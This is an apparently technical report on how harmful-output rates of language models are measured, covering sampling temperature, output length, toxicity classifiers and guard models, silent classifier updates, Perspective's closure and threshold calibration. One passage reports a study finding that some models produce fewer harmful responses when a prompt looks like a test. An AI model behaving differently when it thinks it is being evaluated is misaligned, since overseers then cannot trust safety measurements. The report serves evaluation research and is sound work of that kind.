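Greedy decoding gives each prompt only one answer, so a test that uses it can miss rare failures altogether. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) took prompts that several models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, then sampled new answers at an unusually high temperature of 2.0. Between 0.72 and 1.40 percent of the new answers were harmful, depending on the model, whereas greedy decoding would have put the rate for those prompts at zero.

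Low temperatures are still popular because they make results repeatable. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), the researchers used a temperature of 0.01 and ran 50 harmful inputs three times on each model. Most models gave consistent responses, and the variance between runs was below 0.001. They avoided a temperature of exactly 0 because it made one model, Vicuna, produce nearly meaningless text. Such a measurement is reliable, but if the product runs at a temperature of 1, it measures the model at a setting customers never use.

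Some sampling settings are inherited from software defaults. *Whispering Experts* (2024) used the RealToxicityPrompts statistic with 25 outputs of up to 20 tokens, but it kept its software library's default of drawing from the 50 most probable tokens instead of using a nucleus of 0.9. The paper reports this, along with its use of 5,000 prompts and a different classifier, so readers can see that its numbers are not directly comparable with those from 2020.

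A system prompt may also have a large effect. It could explain much of the elevenfold gap between the failure rates Anthropic measured through its API and on its website, although the two settings may have differed in other ways. A researcher who leaves the system prompt empty may therefore get a very different rate from the one on the website.

### Length and truncation

A 20-token limit often cuts off a model's output mid-sentence or even mid-word. Welbl and colleagues found that this can make toxicity classifiers flag harmless text, for example when "assessment" is cut to "ass". They also thought that 20 tokens often gave too little context to judge a text.

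They therefore reran their tests with up to 100 tokens and removed any incomplete sentence at the end. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability of their standard model fell from 0.44 to 0.37. It fell from 0.28 to 0.13 for a model trained on data without the more toxic documents, but only from 0.25 to 0.22 for the standard model with PPLM. PPLM had looked slightly better than filtering the training data in the short test, but looked clearly worse in the long one.

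Welbl and colleagues describe the two sets of results as similar overall, which is fair for the general pattern but not for this pair. They changed the length and the trimming together, so the results do not show how much each change contributed.

Longer text can also raise scores. *GLM-130B* (2022) let a Chinese and English model write up to 128 tokens but scored only the first complete sentence, because Perspective's scores seemed to rise with sentence length. Scoring one sentence was also meant to allow a fair comparison between models that divide text into tokens differently, since 20 tokens may be 15 words for one model and 10 for another. But this method misses any insult after the first sentence. The Aya researchers instead recorded the length of each output to check whether it was related to toxicity.

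At the other extreme, a model may write nothing. Perspective could not score empty text, so *GLaM* (2021) gave empty continuations a toxicity of 0, on the grounds that they could represent a chatbot's refusal to respond. This is sensible for counting harm, but it means that a model's rate can improve when it fails to answer. A report should therefore give the number of empty outputs next to the rate.

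Long texts exceed Perspective's 501-character limit, which, as Hartmann and colleagues note, the published documentation did not mention. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a set of prompts in several languages, shortened its texts to 20 kilobytes before scoring them, because Perspective would accept no more. If the 501-character limit applied, most of a 20-kilobyte text had no influence on its score.

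They also split each document exactly in half by character count, which can cut the last word of a prompt in two. They expected models to handle this and thought it might make the test more demanding. Because the cut word is part of the test input, it is less of a problem than a cut word in an output, which can cause a flag that doesn't reflect the model's behavior.

### One name for several statistics

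Even when two papers use the same prompts and settings, they may define "toxicity probability" differently. *GLaM* uses the term for the score Perspective gives a single text, and *GLM-130B* uses it for the average of such scores over 25 continuations. Gehman and colleagues use it for the share of prompts with at least one toxic output. If a prompt's 25 continuations all scored 0.3, the average would be 0.3, but the prompt would not count toward Gehman and colleagues' share. If one continuation scored 0.9 and the rest 0, the average would be below 0.04, but the prompt would count.

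*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026), which tests seven open models, seems to mix two of these meanings. It defines toxicity probability as the average toxicity score across outputs, expressed as a percentage, and expected maximum toxicity as the highest score a model could reach on a set of prompts.

Their results do not fit those definitions. For Mistral 7B on toxic prompts, they report a toxicity probability of 99.50 percent and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.86. The average score cannot be 0.995 if the highest score is 0.86. The same contradiction appears for all seven models on toxic prompts.

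The numbers would make sense under the older definition, in which case 99.5 percent of prompts produced at least one toxic output. The researchers probably calculated this, but a reader relying on their wording would think that Mistral's typical output scored 0.995. Printing the formula and the value of k would have prevented the confusion.

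## Choosing a classifier whose results can be repeated

Once the outputs exist, the researcher has to choose a classifier to label them. An appendix to *Whispering Experts* compares eight classifiers on the same texts, and the share they flagged ranged from 6 to 88 percent. Six of them were:

| Classifier | Texts flagged | Agreement with Perspective (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 55.7% | – |
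| Trained on Jigsaw's toxicity data | 41.2% | 0.66 |
| Trained on offensive-language data | 75.6% | 0.47 |
| Trained on a collection of 13 datasets, for hate speech | 17.1% | 0.15 |
| Trained on the MLMA hate-speech dataset | 87.8% | 0.12 |
| Trained on a 2018 dataset by Founta and others | 6.0% | 0.01 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the spread comes from different definitions, since a hate-speech classifier should ignore an insult unrelated to anyone's group. But even the classifier that agreed most closely with Perspective, which was trained on Jigsaw's own data, flagged about a quarter fewer texts. A researcher who changes classifiers halfway through a project therefore can't directly compare the old and new rates.

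The researchers made this comparison because they wanted to replace Perspective, which Jigsaw could change without notice. Nobody outside the company could keep using an old version. A rate is repeatable only if the classifier gives the same text the same label later.

### How each kind of classifier labels a text

The simplest classifiers in common use are small neural networks, often versions of BERT with about 100 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). The network splits a text into tokens, processes them together and produces one number, z, which can be positive or negative. A logistic function then turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

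score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 2 gives 0.88. In training, the developer shows the network thousands of labelled texts and adjusts its parameters until violations tend to score high and acceptable texts low. Anyone who keeps a copy of the parameters (the weights) can score the same text years later and get the same answer, apart from tiny rounding differences. But the training labels determine what counts as a violation, so changing the definition means collecting new labels and training again.

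Detoxify is a free package of such networks from the company Unitary. Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta* page describes Detoxify's three main models. Their training data includes Jigsaw comments, each rated by up to ten people. Unitary warns that the models are likely to classify a comment containing swearing as toxic, even if the writer is joking about themselves. The latest release is *detoxify 0.5.2* (2024).

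Perspective is also a trained network, but it runs on Jigsaw's servers. A researcher sends it a text and receives scores for toxicity and five narrower attributes, such as insult and threat. Hartmann and colleagues say it became popular partly because it was free, replied in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. Its scores were inconsistent across languages, however. In one study they cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

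OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a similar free service for text and images. It returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score for each of 13 categories. OpenAI defines the violence category as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, so an ordinary murder mystery could trigger it. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so a researcher who only counts flags may record some of a chatbot's refusals as failures.

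Guard models are usually much larger than BERT, and many write their verdict as text. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" using a standard list of hazards. Google's ShieldGemma gives a probability of violation for each of four policies, and Allen AI's WildGuard judges separately whether a response is harmful and whether it is a refusal. To get a single label from all three, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) counted a ShieldGemma result as unsafe if any of the four probabilities exceeded 0.5, and called a response unsafe if at least two of the three guards did. Under the ShieldGemma rule, adding a fifth policy could raise the flagged rate but not lower it.

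Recent guard models include Meta's Llama Guard 4 (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025) and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1. They differ in how far a researcher can change the definition they apply. *TRACE* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard as supporting user-defined categories, but not Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard or Qwen3Guard.

Granite Guardian also accepts custom criteria, and outputs "yes" when a text meets the criterion. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *GraniteGuardian* tells users to phrase each criterion as a violation, because Mozilla.ai's software treats "yes" as unsafe. If someone entered "the answer is polite", the software would count polite answers as violations.

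gpt-oss-safeguard reasons through the researcher's policy before it gives a label. In OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company recommends this approach for new kinds of harm, for subtle cases and for teams with too few labelled examples to train a classifier. It takes more time and computing power than a small network. OpenAI also acknowledges, TechInformed reports, that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks.

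An LLM judge can read the whole conversation and return a label, a score or an explanation. Researchers need to test separately how often it agrees with people. Even an accurate judge may not give a repeatable rate, because most of the strongest models, like Perspective, run on a company's servers, where the company can change them.

### What silent updates did to published results

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time. It announced some changes in an online group but told users it could not announce them all. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect of these changes by rescoring old texts with Perspective. Since the texts had not changed, any difference in the scores had to come from the classifier.

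They began with RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored in 2020:

| | Published in 2020 | Rescored in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts labelled toxic** | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| **Prompts labelled non-toxic** | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| **Average score of a prompt** | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| **Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more** | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49 percent fall in toxic prompts, although the counts in their table give 46 percent. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

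Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for the prompt "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for one about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The score for "The reason we're such consummate bullshitters is" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. The newer version was probably better, at least for texts like these, but the same model would look less toxic when tested with it than when tested in 2020.

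Researchers also commonly mixed versions within a single experiment, scoring new outputs with the current Perspective but sorting prompts into toxic and non-toxic using the labels from 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this made models look less toxic than scoring both with the current version, especially on toxic prompts. This is probably because the prompts that lost their toxic label when rescored were less provocative than the ones that kept it, so leaving them in the toxic group lowered that group's average.

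Pozzobon and colleagues next tested HELM, a Stanford benchmark that was less than six months old. Its maintainers had scored each model's outputs only once, when they added the model. Rescoring the outputs of all 37 models in April 2023 changed the toxic fraction for 13 models and the rank of 24.

OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the furthest. Its toxic fraction fell from 10.7 to 9.0 percent even though its output had not changed, and it rose from 35th place to 23rd (first place is the least toxic). Microsoft's TNLGv2 7B stayed at 9.6 percent but dropped two places because other models overtook it. The ranking was sensitive because many models had nearly the same rate, so a difference of 1.7 points could move a model twelve places. Cohere's models, which led by a wider margin, stayed near the top.

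Updates to Perspective also affected research on making models less toxic. UDDIA, a method for steering a model as it writes, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2 percent in a paper accepted a few months earlier. Rescoring the same outputs gave 23.6 percent. The UDDIA team had copied its comparison figures from the 2021 DExperts paper, so they were comparing scores from different versions of Perspective.

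Rescoring also made UDDIA look more toxic relative to the other methods, and made further training on non-toxic text look less toxic, so old scores can't be converted to new ones by a simple rule such as multiplying them all by 0.7. The only reliable fix is to rescore the original outputs, which is possible only if somebody has kept them.

### The closure of Perspective

Researchers will soon be unable to rescore text with Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until 31 December 2026, and the company will not offer direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

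To find out how much research depends on it, Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases and identified 241 papers that used or studied Perspective:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Tested it as one classifier among others | 83 |
| Evaluated language models | 61 |
| Measured online discussion for social science | 50 |
| Filtered training data | 29 |
| Criticised the tool itself | 18 |

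The first author sorted the papers by hand, mostly from extracts. A language model used as a check assigned the same type of use to 80 percent of the papers, and the team changed only three labels after looking at the disagreements. The boundaries between categories are therefore somewhat uncertain, but the scale of the dependence is clear.

Hartmann and colleagues also ran 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, through Perspective between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and released the scores for 5.9 million texts. Perspective gives users no version number, so they recorded the time of each request instead. They published record numbers and scores but not the texts, so anyone using the scores has to find the original datasets, and some of the posts may have disappeared.

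A researcher can use the release to see where a new classifier differs from Perspective, but not to get a Perspective score for a model that comes out in 2027. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the release only for historical comparisons and want new evaluations to rely on human labels where possible. Anyone with unscored outputs from an older study has until the end of December to score them with Perspective.

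### Objections to the replacements

Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a replacement, including a fixed version that others can cite and a clear statement of what the tool measures. In their view, no available classifier meets both of these requirements.

Critics object that Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and covers only seven languages, but researchers can download and keep its weights. The model's name is not enough to identify those weights, because Unitary replaced the weights of "multilingual" in 2021 and has also replaced those of "unbiased", keeping both names. A notice on Unitary's Hugging Face page, where many people download the models, warns that those copies give different results from the Detoxify package. Two teams could truthfully report that they used "Detoxify unbiased" and still get different rates on the same outputs.

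Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI's moderation endpoint for its fixed categories and for offering only "omni-moderation-latest", a name that stays the same when the model changes. OpenAI plans to upgrade the model continuously and warns that policies based on its scores may need adjusting. But the criticism about versions is slightly overstated, because OpenAI's technical reference, *Moderations*, also lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26.

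A dated version protects a researcher from silent changes only while the company runs it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company shut down a numbered predecessor, text-moderation-007, on 27 October 2025, six months after giving notice.

Hartmann and colleagues prefer open-weight guard models to closed services because a researcher can store the exact model, though they are concerned about untracked changes to prompts.

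They acknowledge that they did not test any replacement against their requirements or estimate what a new tool would cost. They also point out that Perspective was unusually easy to criticise because Jigsaw published its training data, documentation and its own bias tests, while closed competitors published much less. Perspective's long list of known faults is therefore not evidence that it was worse than a tool nobody can inspect.

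### Rules that change a guard model's rate

Even with fixed weights, a guard model's rate depends on how the researcher turns its answers into flags. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 guard models on 79,331 texts, of which 54.7 percent counted as unsafe. They report sensitivity and precision, and the flagged rate follows from those:

flagged rate = sensitivity × share of unsafe texts / precision

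For some of the models, this gives:

| Guard model | Sensitivity | Precision | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84% | 69% | 67% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as safe | 47% | 89% | 29% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 69% | 77% | 49% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45% | 82% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 79% | 23% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 25% | 81% | 17% |

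Qwen3Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or controversial. The first two rows show its results on the same texts and differ only in how the researcher treated the controversial label, but that choice more than doubled the flagged rate.

The table is weaker evidence about which guard is best. About 85 percent of the texts were sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and Harsh and colleagues took their labels from the Perspective scores supplied with that dataset. By 2023, Perspective no longer rated as toxic nearly half of the prompts it had rated toxic in 2020. A guard model that labeled the arthropod text safe would have been marked wrong under the 2020 labels. The study also tested the guards only on prompts, but measuring a language model's flagged rate requires labeling its responses.

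A classifier may label a response unsafe even when the response is empty. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether models behave more safely when a prompt looks like a test. The researchers used a Qwen model to label 5,040 outputs, then labelled them again with Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard labelled 45 percent of the empty responses unsafe, apparently because it judged the user's harmful request when there was no answer to read. The researchers overrode those labels and counted every empty response as safe.

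The two judges still differed in what they counted. The Qwen judge flagged a response only if it supplied the harmful content, while Llama Guard also flagged refusals that went into detail about what they were refusing. For one model, the Qwen judge flagged 48 outputs and Llama Guard flagged 124. Both found the fewest harmful responses when the prompt looked like a test. But in a comparison across four other models, the effect of the test-like prompt was statistically significant for three under the Qwen judge and for one under Llama Guard.

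Changing the guard model does not always change the conclusion. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested a defence against harmful requests with four different guard models. The three alternatives agreed with the main one on only 85 to 91 percent of 467 responses, but the share of harmful requests that got past the defence stayed between 1.96 and 2.82 percent with all four.

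The rate was low with every guard, which is good evidence that the defence works. The rates would be less useful for comparing two good defences, because the highest of the four is 44 percent above the lowest. A rival defence that scored 2.8 percent with a different guard might be just as safe.

### LLM judges and the same problem again

Researchers who replace Perspective with a hosted LLM judge still depend on a classifier that a company can change or withdraw. The model name in their code may be an alias, which the company can point to a newer model. For a time, "gpt-4-turbo-preview" pointed to the dated version gpt-4-0125-preview. If researchers report only the alias, readers can't tell from the paper which model judged the outputs.

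Using the dated name solves this until the provider retires the model. OpenAI currently plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. It gave customers six months' notice for the first pair and three months' notice for the second. Some customers may be able to pay for continued access, but most researchers who used GPT-4o as a judge will not be able to repeat their measurements after the shutdown.

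The tools around a judge can also disappear. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its hosted graders and for prompts stored on its platform. A team that had kept its judging instructions only there needed to copy them before that date.

A team can label the same outputs with the retiring judge and its replacement while both are still available. If the old judge flags 4 percent and the new one flags 6 percent, readers will know not to treat a rise from 4 to 6 percent after the switch as a change in the language model. The team needs to do this for every language model in the comparison because, as with Perspective, a new judge may shift some models' rates more than others.

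The prompt needs a fixed version too. A classifier asked "Is this response harmful?" might flag a refusal that describes a poison in detail, while one asked "Does this response give the user usable help with a harmful act?" should not. The instructions, the examples and the order of the answer options are all part of the classifier, and a team that edits any of them has to treat the result as a new classifier.

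Judges also generate their answers by sampling, so the same judge with the same prompt may flag a text on one run and pass it on the next. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are borderline and the judge flags each of them half the time. It would flag 50 on average, and usually between 40 and 60. The flagged rate could therefore move by a percentage point in either direction with no change in the outputs.

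Individual labels would be much less stable than the rate. Two runs would disagree on about 50 of the 100 borderline outputs, even if both flagged exactly 50. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this variation, although small differences in how a company's servers carry out the calculation can still change an answer. Researchers can also run the judge several times on each output and take the majority label. The published result should then give the number of runs and how often they disagreed.

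### What to fix and publish

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers release their outputs, scores and code, along with the date of scoring. Later experience with guard models and LLM judges adds a few items. A researcher who wants others to be able to repeat a flagged rate should fix and publish:

- **The exact classifier.** For downloaded weights, this means the version and a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. For a hosted service, it means a dated version and not an alias.
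- **The full prompt**, including the policy, any examples, the sampling settings and the number of runs.
- **The threshold**, along with the rules for middle labels such as "controversial", for empty outputs and for errors.
- **The date of scoring**, which may be the only clue to the version if the company does not give one.
- **The generations**, meaning every output of the language model, with its prompt and its individual score or label.
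- **The results on a control set**, a fixed collection of texts that the researcher rescores each time.

The generations are the most valuable item on the list because they let another team apply a new classifier to both old and new models, even after the original classifier can no longer be used. If the generations are unavailable, Pozzobon and colleagues advise readers to assume that the published scores are out of date and not safe to compare.

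The proposed control set is for benchmarks that keep adding models. The maintainers rescore it whenever they add a new model, and if the results have changed, they rescore every earlier model. If they can't rescore a model, they mark its result as outdated or remove it.

A control set needs many texts that score close to the threshold, because a small update will change their labels first. The researcher should compare the scores text by text as well as in total. If an update adds 20 flags and removes 20 others, the control set's flagged rate will stay the same, but another model's outputs may contain far more texts of the kind the classifier now flags than of the kind it no longer flags.

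## Turning scores into flags with a threshold

Publishing a threshold lets other teams repeat a measurement, but the threshold may still be a poor choice. Suppose that the classifier in the first example, which flagged 40 of 1,000 outputs, used a threshold of 0.5. Human raters had judged 50 of the outputs to be violations. Other thresholds might have produced these counts:

| Threshold | Flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Misses |
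|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 42 | 58 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 32 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches 12 more violations but adds 48 wrong flags. Raising it to 0.7 removes most of the wrong flags, but the classifier then misses 32 of the 50 violations. The flagged rate ranges from 2 to 10 percent for the same outputs and classifier.

### Why 0.5 is a convention

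A threshold of 0.5 makes sense if the scores are true probabilities and a wrong flag is exactly as bad as a miss. It is then best to flag any text that is more likely than not to be a violation. If the two mistakes are not equally bad, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is:

threshold = cost of a wrong flag / (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a miss)

If a miss is four times as bad as a wrong flag, the threshold should be 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2.

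This rule helps a company decide which answers to block, but it is less useful for estimating a rate. If 100 outputs each had a 30 percent chance of being a violation, a threshold of 0.5 would flag none of them, although about 30 would be violations.

Even studies that use 0.5 do not always apply it the same way. In one section of the RealToxicityPrompts paper, Gehman and colleagues call a text toxic if it scores above 0.5, and in another if it scores at least 0.5. Their code uses "above", according to Pozzobon and colleagues. The difference affects only texts that score exactly 0.5, which should be rare when scores have many decimal places. But in *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found that scores can repeat, with a few exact values making up more than a tenth of Perspective's scores for tweets from German-speaking countries.

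Other studies use higher thresholds. Nogara and colleagues put the usual range at about 0.5 to 0.7 and cite a study of YouTube comments that used 0.9 to identify ethnic insults. Hartmann and colleagues give 0.7 as an example of an ad hoc choice and add that many papers do not report their threshold. Jigsaw's guidance on thresholds had been validated only for particular tasks and collections of text.

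A threshold can also be stricter in one language than in another. Nogara and colleagues translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions with Perspective. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. On average, a moderator using the same threshold for both would have removed four times as many tweets in German. Translating Italian tweets hardly changed their scores, which suggests that translation itself isn't the main cause of the gap, though it might have softened some insults.

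### What a score of 0.7 means

Researchers disagree about whether Perspective's scores are probabilities. Gehman and colleagues treat them as probabilities because Jigsaw calibrated them with isotonic regression. This method fits a curve to texts that people have labelled. The curve never falls as the raw score rises, and it converts each raw score into the share of texts with similar scores that are toxic. Welbl and colleagues also call the scores calibrated. But Nogara and colleagues write that a score has no meaning in absolute terms, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic.

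Both sides can be right, because calibration depends on how common violations are. In a dataset where half the texts are toxic, the odds that a text is toxic are 1 to 1 before scoring. A score of 0.9 raises them to 9 to 1, so this score must be nine times as common among toxic texts as among acceptable ones. If only 1 percent of a model's outputs are toxic, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same score raises them to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 percent.

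For a score s and a share of violations r (the base rate), the general formula is:

adjusted score = s r / (s r + (1 − s)(1 − r))

| Original score | r = 1% | r = 5% | r = 20% | r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 11% | 37% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 32% | 69% | 90% |

A text that scores 0.5 is therefore no more likely to be a violation than an output picked at random. When r is 1 percent, a text needs a score of 0.99 to have a 50 percent chance of being toxic. The adjustment keeps the texts in the same order, so at that rate, flagging adjusted scores above 0.5 would flag the same texts as a threshold of 0.99 on the original scores.

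The same score is also weaker evidence of toxicity as a model improves. A score of 0.9 is fairly good evidence that a text is toxic if the model produces toxic text 20 percent of the time, but weak evidence if it does so 1 percent of the time. This may partly explain why human raters in a study by Welbl and colleagues disagreed with high scores more often after strong detoxification.

The formula assumes that toxic outputs score like the toxic comments in Jigsaw's dataset and acceptable outputs score like the acceptable comments, so that only the mix of the two has changed. The formula also requires an estimate of r, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out.

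*Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) compared Perspective scores with human judgments of tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 election. Five trained annotators labeled each of 1,000 tweets, 50 from each 0.05 band of scores. A tweet that scored about 0.7 had only a 20 percent chance of being judged toxic by a majority of annotators.

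The formula gives that answer if about 10 percent of all the tweets were toxic. The real share was probably lower, since no annotator labelled more than 103 of the 1,000 sampled tweets toxic, and the sample almost certainly contained far more high-scoring tweets than ordinary traffic does. With a lower share, the formula would give a chance below 20 percent. The formula therefore corrects in the right direction here but probably by too much, and labels from the texts being measured are a better guide.

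### A threshold that reverses a ranking

Changing the threshold may also change which model looks worse. Suppose that two models each produce 1,000 outputs:

| | Outputs above 0.5 | Outputs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 60 (6%) | 10 (1%) |
| **Model B** | 40 (4%) | 25 (2.5%) |

Model A's flag rate is 1.5 times model B's at a threshold of 0.5, but model B's is 2.5 times model A's at 0.8. The order reverses because model A has 50 outputs with scores between the two thresholds, while model B has only 15.

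Human labels could show which model produces more violations. If raters judged 20 percent of the middle group and 80 percent of the top group to be violations, model A would have 18 violations above 0.5 and model B would have 23. If the middle group's share were 40 percent instead, the totals would be 28 and 26, and model A would be worse. Model A is worse whenever the share of violations in the middle group is more than about 43 percent of the share in the top group. This calculation omits violations that scored below 0.5, and counting them could change the order again.

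Real rankings can be more stable than this. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) tested 11 models at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. One model's rate fell from 87.4 to 49.7 percent over that range, but the order of the models hardly changed. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, stayed above 0.95 for every pair of thresholds.

That is good evidence that the broad ranking did not depend on the researchers' default threshold of 0.3. It is weaker evidence about the order of models with similar rates, because in a list of 11, five separate pairs of neighbours could swap places and the correlation would still be above 0.95. The researchers also did not go above 0.5, where many toxicity studies set their thresholds.

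### How guard models' scores behave

A guard model that writes "safe" or "unsafe" can also provide a score. Before it writes the label, it assigns a number, z, to each possible token. A researcher with access to these numbers can compare the two labels:

score = e^(z for "unsafe") / (e^(z for "safe") + e^(z for "unsafe"))

If "unsafe" gets 3 and "safe" gets 1, the score is 0.88.

These scores are often poorly calibrated. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models. They grouped each model's labels by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of labels that were correct, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A guard model that was 95 percent confident in every label but right 75 percent of the time would have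 an ECE of 20 percent.

On four sets of model responses, the guards' average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 11.4 percent for MD-Judge to 28.0 percent for a Llama-based classifier from the HarmBench project, with Llama Guard 3 at 24.0 percent. The researchers consider an ECE above 10 percent poor. Several guards gave most of their labels with more than 90 percent confidence, and many of those labels were wrong.

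The error also depended on which model wrote the response. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard's ECE was 9.2 percent for responses from Qwen and 37.3 percent for responses from Koala, an older chatbot. Small samples tend to inflate ECE, so some of this difference may be noise. Still, a score of 0.7 may mean different things for different models, in which case a common threshold would not treat them equally. ECE does not show whether the guard flags too much or too little, so a researcher cannot use it to correct the rate.

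The best threshold may also be far from 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tests guard models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 on both prompts and responses was highest at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. The researchers conclude that testing such guards at 0.5 can understate their performance.

But 0.1 is not a good default for everyone. Harmful texts were common in that benchmark, so a low threshold could catch many of them while keeping the share of wrong flags acceptable. If only 1 percent of a chatbot's answers are harmful, most of the answers flagged at the same threshold might be harmless.

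The flag rate of Gemma 3 27B, a general model prompted to act as a guard, hardly changed with the threshold, and the model tended to flag too many texts. A rate can stay constant across thresholds because the judge gives almost every text an extreme score, whether or not those scores are correct. The benchmark includes a "sensitive" category for texts on which human annotators had no clear majority. The researchers expected middling scores for these texts, but all three guards they examined often scored them as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

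### Alternatives to a conventional threshold

One remedy is to choose the threshold using human labels on outputs from the models under test. To estimate a rate, the researcher looks for the threshold at which wrong flags and misses are equal in number, because the flagged rate then matches the human-judged rate. In the first table of this section, that threshold is a little below 0.5. The researcher should check it on a second set of labelled outputs, since it may fit chance features of the first.

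Choosing a threshold at which misses and wrong flags cancel out assumes that violations are about equally common in the labelled outputs and in the rest. Suppose that 5 percent of a model's outputs are violations, and the chosen threshold produces 15 misses and 15 wrong flags per 1,000 outputs. If the classifier were just as sensitive and specific on a model with a true rate of 1 percent, it would flag about 2.3 percent of that model's outputs. The researcher would then have to correct the rate for the classifier's errors.

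The choice of threshold also depends on whose labels the researcher uses, since even people in the same demographic group often disagree about what counts as toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that setting a separate threshold for each person improved a toxicity classifier's accuracy by 86 percent, while setting one for each demographic group improved it by only 22 percent.

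Another option is to report the rate at many thresholds. If model A's rate is higher than model B's at every threshold, the ranking does not depend on the choice of threshold. This needs no new labels and would have revealed the reversal in the invented example. However, the comparison assumes that a given score means the same thing for both models, which the WildGuard results call into question. It also gives readers a range of rates with no way to tell which is closest to what people would find.

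A researcher can also avoid a threshold by averaging calibrated scores. As Vidgen and colleagues explain, fifty outputs that each have a 20 percent chance of being toxic should include about ten toxic ones, but a threshold of 0.5 would count none. Their own results would have depended on the threshold they chose. One candidate, Ivan Lewis, received two tweets that scored above 0.8 and ten above 0.7, and the apparent timing of the abuse also changed with the threshold.

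Averaging works only if the scores are calibrated for the outputs being measured. If 950 acceptable outputs each scored 0.05, the raw scores would add more than 47 violations to the total, even though none of those outputs is a violation. Vidgen and colleagues therefore used their labels to convert Perspective's scores into probabilities. They tested the conversion on labelled tweets they had set aside, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for toxic, 0 for not). The conversion lowered the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.06. Giving every tweet a probability of 0.5 would also have produced 0.25, so the raw scores were no more accurate as probabilities than a constant 0.5.

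Vidgen and colleagues used 1,000 tweets with five labels each for the conversion. They found that fewer labels could be enough, but the curve was least certain between about 0.5 and 0.8, where researchers usually set their thresholds. They suggest collecting extra labels in that range.

Temperature scaling is a simpler way to calibrate a guard model. The researcher divides both z values by a constant T, chosen to fit some labelled texts. With T = 2, the guard's score of 0.88 in the earlier example becomes 0.73. Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it cannot change the flagged rate at that threshold, though it can change the rate at a threshold of 0.8.

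Liu and colleagues chose T on one small dataset and applied it to the others. The average error on responses fell for eight of the nine guards, but by no more than 3.3 percentage points. For the ninth, MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated, the error rose from 11.4 to 14.5 percent. A correction fitted to one kind of text may therefore make the scores worse on another.

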